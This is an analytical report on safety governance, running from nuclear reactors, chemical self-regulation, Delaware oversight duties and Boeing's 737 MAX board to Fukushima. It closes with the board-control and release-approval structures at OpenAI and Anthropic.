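Hausman suggests that the new owners were more careful because they had more to lose from a shutdown. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of profit every day it stands idle. The old utilities had less reason to worry because they could recover their costs from customers. Experience may also explain the difference. Few of the old utilities had owned more than one or two reactors, while some buyers put together large fleets and could spread good practice between plants.

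If Hausman's explanation is right, the profit motive helped only because a regulator could shut down an unsafe plant. She warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules. It might also not hold at a plant about to close, since its owner has little future profit to protect.

The improvement may have been smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which they could not distinguish from chance once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). It is therefore uncertain whether selling the reactors made them safer, but neither analysis found that it made them more dangerous.

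American scientists also found no widespread lapses in safety after deregulation in US aviation, US railways and British nuclear power, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. Air and rail travel became safer over the long term. This evidence is weaker than Hausman's because flying was becoming safer anyway as aircraft improved.

How carefully a regulator oversees an operator may matter more than whether the operator is public or private. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that American reactors with longer reviews before receiving an operating licence went on to have fewer reportable safety events, even after adjustment for many other differences between reactors. Long reviews may have caught faults early, but slowly licensed reactors may also have differed in ways the adjustments missed.

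### Chemical companies that joined a safety programme

AI developers largely write their own safety rules, as the chemical industry once tried to do. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the following years the American public came to distrust the whole industry. In 1989 its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no one for falling short in the programme's first decade.

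King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each factory with others of similar size that made similar products.

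Members were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and their relative performance then improved more slowly. King and Lenox are fairly confident that membership did not speed up improvement, but much less confident that it slowed it down. When they compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, they found no clear effect, but few companies joined or left after the first year, so this test had little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make them look worse.

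The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and the public may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme, in which case joining shielded a company from some scrutiny. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one chemical company's accidents did less harm to other companies after the industry began regulating itself. A better reputation could bring that benefit even if the industry's factories were no cleaner.

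The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and concluded that membership reduced accidents. Safer or more dangerous companies might have been keener to join, so they relied on differences in how much pressure companies faced from regulators over pollution, assuming that this pressure pushed companies to join but did not affect accidents in any other way. That assumption is open to doubt, because a company in trouble over pollution may become more careful about everything.

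From 2005, members of the chemical programme had to let outside certifiers check their work. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Proposals that rely on outside audits of AI developers could have the same weakness, because an auditor who finds a problem may have no power to make the company fix it. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", and they contrasted the chemical programme with the reactor industry's own safety body, which had the backing of a federal regulator.

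### Routine violations and rare disasters

These studies count frequent events because disasters are too rare to show which kind of owner is safer. Drawing conclusions about catastrophes from them requires assuming that operators with fewer small failures also run a lower risk of a big one. Hausman states this assumption and acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly. The assumption is reasonable for reactors, where a serious accident may begin with the kind of malfunction she counted, but less so for a water utility that reports its test results late.

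Deliberate misuse is even harder to study with statistics, because the person responsible tries to keep it out of the records. Peter Williams sold Trenchant's hacking tools for two and a half years before the FBI alerted the company, and any statistics compiled during that time would have shown no thefts there. Environmental inspectors don't record whether executives secretly use their company's technology for themselves, so the better compliance of private power plants is almost no evidence about whether private companies are safer from misuse by their own bosses.

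All the American studies of pollution and reactors also depended on a government that defined violations or required operators to report. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies only because federal law had required factories to publish their emissions since 1987, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody yet has ten years of comparable reports from AI developers.

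## Corporate boards and industry self-regulation in hazardous industries

A company's directors can often dismiss a reckless chief executive before a regulator would act. American company law gives directors a weak duty to watch for serious dangers. Nuclear power companies also agreed to inspect each other, which worked far better than the chemical industry's self-regulation programme.

### The duty of oversight

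Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's judges decide what duties their directors owe. The leading case concerns Caremark, a health-care company that paid doctors for consulting and research while some of them were sending it patients. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of patients on government health insurance. An indictment in August 1994 charged that a Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million to distribute a single drug. The next day shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, so any money recovered would go to the company. Caremark later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all.

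*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) created the duty of oversight, which requires directors to try in good faith to make sure that information about serious problems reaches them. The judge saw a "very low probability" that Caremark's directors had broken this duty. They had an ethics hotline, an internal audit plan and an outside auditor who had found no material weakness. The shareholders had first asked directors who were also executives to give up stock options, but the settlement replaced that demand with a new compliance committee, and the directors paid nothing.

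Directors can break the duty by never setting up a system for reporting risks to the board, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were neglecting their job rather than merely doing it badly. The distinction matters because Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and its courts treat bad faith as disloyalty.

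Few boards lack any oversight system. Delaware's chief justice, Strine (2019), explained in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight usually lose because they have to admit that the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors. Judges dismissed cases on this ground against the directors of General Motors, whose faulty ignition switches had killed customers, and Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages. Shareholders must also show that so many directors are compromised that the board cannot decide fairly whether the company should sue.

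### What changed in 2019

*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell Creameries, which made little besides ice cream. In 2015 its products infected customers with listeria, a bacterium, and three of them died. The company's tests had found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew, but the minutes of the board's meetings recorded no discussion of it. In September 2014 the directors heard that a sanitation audit had gone well. They met on 19 February 2015, the day that swabs from the Texas factory tested positive, and again did not discuss listeria. The company began a limited recall four days later, and the board discussed listeria two days after that. In March, as the outbreak grew, the board passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

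A lower court had dismissed the case, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside testing and government inspections, and that the shareholders' real complaint was that these had worked badly. Strine and his fellow judges reversed that decision. The manuals and inspections were evidence of what managers did, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must report on it. Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company that sells one kind of food, and held that a board must make its own effort to monitor such a risk.

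The legal test stayed the same, but directors could no longer defend themselves by pointing out that the company obeyed its regulator. Part of the appeal also depended on whether one director was independent. The shareholders needed to cast doubt on the independence of eight directors, and the lower court had found that they had done so for seven. The eighth had spent his career at Blue Bell under the chief executive's family, which had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him.

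Judges have since been more willing to let such cases proceed, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*. They have also extended the duty to executives, who must report serious warning signs to their superiors. But judges still ask whether a board tried to oversee the company, and Strine said his court was not examining how well an oversight system worked. A board can therefore satisfy much of the duty with a committee that meets every quarter, even if the committee asks only easy questions.

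Shareholders also need documents to prove their case. In 2025 Delaware changed its law so that they can usually demand only formal records, such as minutes and board papers, not directors' emails. Blue Bell's shareholders relied mostly on minutes, so they could probably still have made their case, but some of the most damaging evidence against Boeing's directors came from emails.

### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

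In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor was wrong, and the pilots couldn't overcome the software's repeated commands.

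Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claim. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places her opinion in a series of cases in which judges have held that independent directors might be personally liable after a product-safety disaster. There was never a trial, so her account of events is what the shareholders could plausibly allege from Boeing's internal documents.

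According to that account, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. The audit committee handled mainly financial risk. Directors heard about the MAX's cost, schedule and sales. Boeing's management had safety review groups, but these did not report to the board, and the company had no regular way of passing employees' safety complaints to the board.

Boeing's directors did not ask for information after the Lion Air crash, and the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to them about it a week later. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, he assured the directors that the coverage was wrong. The board held its first call about the crash on 23 November, more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors considered an internal investigation but postponed it, and a second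 aircraft crashed the next month.

David Calhoun, the lead director, later told reporters that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. Zurn concluded from the documents that neither claim was true, by which time Calhoun had become chief executive.

The directors settled two months after her ruling. Their insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, less legal fees, and OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021) reports that neither the directors nor Boeing had to pay anything. One of the pension funds that led the case expected the sum to be the largest recovery in a Delaware suit of this kind, according to the Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado's *Statements on Proposed Settlement of Boeing Lawsuit* (2021). The settlement was about 1 per cent of the roughly $20 billion that the grounding cost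 Boeing. The victims' families got none of it, because the suit was about harm to the company.

Boeing also promised to add another director with experience in aviation or product safety, bar its chief executive from chairing the board, and have an ombudsperson hear employees' safety concerns for five years, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the shareholders. Zurn later approved the settlement, as the firm announced in *$237.5 Boeing Derivative Suit Settlement Granted Final Approval*.

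In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Nobody died. The next month, a group of experts working for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, reported that Boeing's new arrangements still left room for retaliation against some engineers who raised concerns. One accident doesn't prove that the reforms failed, but it is hard to argue that they fixed the problems at the factory.

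### The board's failure and the regulator's

Many of the engineers who checked the MAX for the FAA worked for Boeing. American law lets the FAA delegate part of its work to a manufacturer's employees, since they know the aircraft best and the agency could never hire enough specialists. The FAA once appointed these employees individually, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed them. Boeing eventually had about 1,500, overseen by an FAA office of around 45 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 had delegated 79 of 91.

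The arrangement put those engineers in a difficult position. In an internal survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Four of the engineers knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS fault in a simulator, which he judged catastrophic, but nobody told the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* reports that the ombudsperson's job was to handle complaints from the engineers who do the FAA's work.

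Boeing's deception explains much of what the FAA missed before the first crash, but not what the FAA did afterwards. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after most other countries had done so.

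A better board might not have prevented the first crash. Directors don't review how many sensors a piece of software relies on, and engineers who didn't tell the FAA might not have told a board committee either. The second crash is much more clearly the board's fault. The directors didn't investigate in the more than four months between the crashes, even after a newspaper reported on the software. The FAA also failed in those months, but that doesn't excuse the board, because either could have stopped the flights alone.

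### Reactor owners who inspected each other

The strongest case for self-regulation began with an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A control-room light suggested the valve had closed, because it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

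The same type of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same designer, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the design company wrote a memo warning that the same thing could happen again, but it never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months, partly so that such warnings would reach every plant. Every company with a power reactor joined. The title of the best-known study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the owners' motive. Another meltdown at any plant could close the whole industry, and the Price-Anderson Act would require all the owners to help pay for the damage.

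Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of about twenty people, a mix of its own staff and engineers and operators from rival plants. The team spends about two weeks watching people work and then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a private yearly meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives how every company's plants had scored. According to Rees, embarrassment over poor scores was effective because the executives cared what the others thought and none of them could dismiss the inspectors as ignorant.

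A bad grade also raised a plant owner's insurance premiums. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It required its customers to belong to INPO and took INPO's grades into account when it set premiums. Shavell thought insurance needed this kind of arrangement, in which the insurer can see how careful the customer is.

INPO could not close a plant, however, and embarrassment did not work on everyone. For years it warned the Philadelphia Electric Company that its Peach Bottom plant was badly run, without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board, blaming top management, and the chief executive soon left. Rees argues from this case that INPO's influence depends on the NRC, because a chief executive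 who ignores a private warning knows that the regulator could act next.

Reactor performance improved greatly after INPO began. Sudden automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. It is hard to know how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same years. Every owner also joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, unlike in the chemical industry.

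The system also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had discovered it. The NRC had considered ordering an earlier shutdown for inspections, and its inspector general concluded that the agency had held back partly to spare the owner the cost.

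INPO keeps its grades and reports from the public so that plant staff will speak openly. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group. The secrecy probably makes people more honest with inspectors, but it means outsiders have to trust INPO and the NRC to act on what they learn.

Other industries may struggle to copy INPO. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling but warned that oil companies compete in ways that electric utilities mostly did not. In the 1980s a utility usually had a local monopoly and lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor. AI developers compete with each other much more like oil companies than like those utilities.

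### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake caused a tsunami about 14 metres high at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had defences against waves of less than 6 metres. The flood knocked out the cooling, and three reactor cores melted. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible. Its executives asked for more research and left the defences as they were. TEPCO gave the regulator this estimate four days before the disaster.

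In 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and chaired by the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials often took jobs in the industry after they retired. In 1993 an official working group considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power asked the operators to draft the reasons why they didn't need to. After an inspector who had worked at Fukushima reported falsified safety records in 2000, officials at the regulator gave his name to TEPCO.

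TEPCO's peers did inspect it. It belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after Chernobyl in 1986, and Japanese companies had set up their own review body in 2005. Neither organization got TEPCO to build a higher seawall. Both countries had peer inspection, but TEPCO had little reason to fear that its regulator would close a plant over an unwelcome finding.

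The regulator was only part of the problem, because another company under the same regulator did much better. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a wave of similar height, but the company had built it almost 15 metres above sea level, and its reactors shut down safely.

TEPCO's shareholders also brought a derivative suit. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen (then roughly $95 billion), far more than they could afford. A higher court overturned the order in 2025, ruling that they could not have been expected to foresee such a wave. The executives have therefore paid nothing, and neither did Boeing's directors, who had insurance. In both cases personal liability did little to make leaders more careful beforehand.

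### Conditions that outsiders can check

These cases suggest several conditions under which boards and industry bodies can restrain management. An investor, insurer or legislator with access to the relevant documents or dates could check each condition at any company.

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Directors hear regularly about the company's main hazard | A committee's written duties, its meeting dates, and minutes that include bad news |
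| Staff can reach directors without going through management | Who receives safety complaints, and who that person reports to |
| Directors respond quickly to a warning | Days from the last serious incident to the first board discussion, and whether the board ordered its own inquiry |
| Enough directors can afford to oppose the chief executive | Who can remove them, who chairs the board, and who they owe their careers to |
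| Outside inspectors know the work and can compare companies | Their previous jobs, their time on site, and whether the board sees their full report |
| A bad inspection is expensive | Cases in which a company paid more for insurance or lost its membership |
| A regulator that doesn't promote the industry can stop the work | The last time it did so against a company's wishes |

Boeing's settlement met the second condition only in part, because the ombudsperson reports to the chief safety officer, an executive. Blue Bell did not meet the first condition at all, and it was weak on the fourth because its chief executive also chaired the board. American reactor owners met the last three conditions best, while TEPCO had the inspectors but lacked the regulator.

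The last condition probably matters most, because a regulator can't fake having shut down a plant. A company can quickly create a safety committee, and Delaware's courts will give it credit for having one. The evidence for the whole list is still thin. It comes from a few disasters and one success, and people who study disasters tend to notice whatever was missing. Plenty of companies without a safety committee have never had a disaster, and court opinions don't cover them.

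All these cases also involved accidents that the executives didn't want. Muilenburg didn't want a 737 MAX to crash, and better information might have changed what he and his directors did. An executive who is secretly misusing the company's technology will try to hide the evidence from the board, and the duty of oversight is then little help. In *Desimone v. Barrows*, which Strine cites, managers deliberately hid their backdating of stock options from the board's audit committee, and the court dismissed the claim against the directors.

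## Who can overrule whom at AI developers

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Few boards have had more legal power over a chief executive than OpenAI's, so the episode is a good test of how much control such power gives a board in practice.

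### OpenAI's board against its staff

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money, capped the profit that investors could make, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. It warned investors that its mission, making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, came before their returns. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. The directors chose their own successors, so nobody had the formal power to overrule them.

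OpenAI's board had six directors. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, who was its president and the board's chair, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three directors worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora, Helen Toner was a policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman then resigned. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did.

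The reasons came out slowly. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that he had misinformed them about the company's safety procedures. Sutskever had written a memo of about 52 pages, at the outside directors' request, in which he accused Altman of lying and of setting his executives against each other. He described the memo under oath in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

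OpenAI's new directors had a law firm investigate Altman's removal, and in March 2024 they published a summary of its conclusions. The firm found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary and Toner's account conflict less than they seem to, because a board that can't believe what its chief executive tells it can't oversee safety, even if it has no concerns about a particular product.

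The staff reversed the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

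Late on 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Altman accepted an investigation and stayed off the board until March.

The directors kept their legal authority throughout those five days. No judge ordered them to reinstate Altman, and no investor could vote them out. They gave way because most of OpenAI's staff might otherwise have left for Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. The work would then have continued inside a company with no duty to put humanity before its shareholders.

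Aschenbrenner's complaint that special governance structures collapsed when first tested is accurate, but the cause of the collapse is less clear. The directors had told the staff almost nothing and had no permanent successor ready. If they had explained themselves, they might have kept a few hundred employees, which might have been enough. Or the money might have decided the outcome whatever they said. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it does show that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive depends on having people willing to work for the next one.

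### What two attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. American states supervise charities, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it was based, could have gone to court to stop the nonprofit from giving up its assets for less than they were worth.

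After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control of the company. The restructuring, completed that October, removed the cap on investors' profits. It gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 per cent of the company's shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

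The attorneys general made their consent conditional on several protections. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not profit. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that has passed the company's own risk tests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board. He is not a director of the company but may attend its board meetings. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it significantly changes its governance.

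On paper, these are among the strongest safety powers any AI developer has given to people outside its management. Public officials can also try to enforce them, unlike a company's own policy.

The overlap between the two boards weakens the foundation's control over the company. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. In practice, the foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors therefore belonged almost entirely to those same directors. Delaware's attorney general asked that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, stay off the company's board. It's also hard for outsiders to know whether the committee uses its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

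The 2023 board already had all the legal power it needed, so none of this would have helped it. Employees now own shares with uncapped returns, so they may have more to lose from a crisis than in 2023.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, and they divided power in a different way. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

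| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters | No |
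| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, helped design it as the company's outside lawyers. Most trusts look after money for particular people, but this one serves the company's own purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for information, though it may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets.

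When Anthropic set up the trust, the trust could elect one of the company's five directors, and this was to rise to three over time. The trust now has seats for five trustees. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees in October, with one seat empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety, and the four trustees' careers seem to fit that description.

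The first draft of the filing left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic's lawyers added the founders' share in a later draft. It gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the vote, no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells or how many of their own they give away. Each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent of his or her stake, and without the special share they would gradually have lost their influence through those gifts.

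The seven founders have one vote each on how to use the share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and chair of the board, therefore need two other founders to vote with them. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' vote. This could happen if some founders abstained, or if one had left and the other six split evenly.

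They also own ordinary shares, which would give each of them about 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the sale, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted the same way, these shares would add about 11 per cent, bringing their total to about 61 per cent, but they don't have to vote their personal shares together.

The arrangement has no fixed end date. It begins to lapse only after fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus, Anthropic takes the share back 450 days later without paying for it. Founder control would thus last about a year and a half after the fifth founder left. While three founders remained, any two of them would be a majority and could direct just over half of Anthropic's votes.

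After that, the trust would keep its own share. KSL reports that the board would split into three groups elected in different years. Outside shareholders would therefore need several years to replace the directors they elect.

### Counting the seven directors

The trust elects "a majority" of Anthropic's board, but one of its choices needs somebody else's approval.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Shareholders elect three directors, and since the founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of that vote, the founders decide all three elections whenever most of them agree. The trust elects three more freely. Rohan Sharma, who advises on AI standards, notes that the seventh seat, which the trust also fills, has extra approval requirements (Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). To fill it, the trust needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to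 control.

The trust can therefore count on three of the seven votes and the founders on three. The seventh director has to be acceptable to both. That could work well, since this might be the only director whom neither side had picked alone. But the trust does not control the board when control would matter, in a dispute with the founders.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the directors on the company's board in the autumn of 2026, just before the share sale. The Amodeis and the investor Yasmin Razavi held the three shareholder seats. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since May. With three directors on each side, a vote could have tied, and the charter then in force let Anthropic's chief executive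 break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

Suppose the trustees decided that Dario Amodei had to go. They could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they could replace any of their own directors who refused to vote against him. With the seventh seat empty, that would give them three votes out of six, which is not a majority. They would need to win over Razavi, or one of the Amodeis, or get a fourth director past the committee. (The tie-break wouldn't save him, since he could hardly vote on his own job without a conflict of interest, but it wouldn't need to, because a tied motion fails.)

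The founders can't easily get rid of the trust either. They can't vote on who the trustees are or use their share to elect the trust's directors. If they wanted a new product and the trust's directors opposed it, the seventh member would again have the deciding vote on a full board.

### Overruling the trust

Critics have worried since Anthropic announced the trust that there is a way around it. According to Morley and fellow lawyers, the original terms allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, in the early years, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route a failsafe against the trustees, and said that the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

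They did not publish the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the share sale, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's shareholders disliked. As late as October 2026, loops could not find an override in the company's charter and guessed that it was in the trust's unpublished agreement. Anthropic publicly filed that agreement later that month, so the complaint about secrecy is now much weaker.

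The complaint about power still stands. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the founders need employees' votes to do it, and they can't if enough employees side with the trust. This would help explain why employees have special shares that carry votes only on limited matters.

The rule probably protects the trust best against a founder whom the staff already distrust, and less well against a popular one. At OpenAI, Altman was a popular chief executive, and over 90 per cent of the staff backed him against the board within a few days and on little information. Anthropic's employees also own stock, so they would lose money if the trust blocked a profitable model. But many of them joined Anthropic because of its position on safety, and they might vote against a founder who tried to remove the trust in order to release something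 dangerous.

Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue if the founders or trustees ignore the trust's terms, but only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Each founder will have about 3.2 per cent of the Class A shares, so a challenger would need roughly as many as three founders combined. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL gives, those shares would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' own company can also enforce the agreement, but investors below the threshold would depend on one of them being willing to do so. These investors keep their other legal rights as shareholders, including the right to sue over the duty of oversight.

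### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Control of the board matters mostly because the board can overrule management, which at Anthropic decides whether a model is safe to release. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team checks whether the model could help people attack computer systems. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and the plan can go ahead.

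The board and the trust must both approve as well in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. For example, if Anthropic found that a model could help someone attack a power grid, but argued that a rival's product already offered the same help, the chief executive could not approve the assessment alone. A veto is sensible here because every company in a race can make that argument. But a chief executive who simply judged the model safe would not need the trust's approval.

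The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust fills both their seats, which gives them some independence from the founders. Neither has made his career in AI, but running a drug company has given Narasimhan useful experience of holding back a profitable product until tests are finished. Boeing's board had no safety committee before the 737 MAX crashes. OpenAI's committee has more formal power because it can halt a release itself.

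Anthropic's nominating committee is less independent. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle board nominations, but it exempts companies that one holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board. The trust's power was meant to make the board independent of management, but Anthropic used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its managers, on the committee that helps choose directors.

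Sharma raises two further questions that a company's share structure doesn't settle. He wants finance chiefs to work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost in computing bills, missed orders and bonuses, and boards to decide what happens to a manager who releases a model without the required approval. The first is more practical, because a chief executive who has already promised a product to customers and reserved the computers to run it will easily find reasons to think it safe.

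### Meta, Google and xAI

The founders of the other large American developers have not set up anything like Anthropic's trust.

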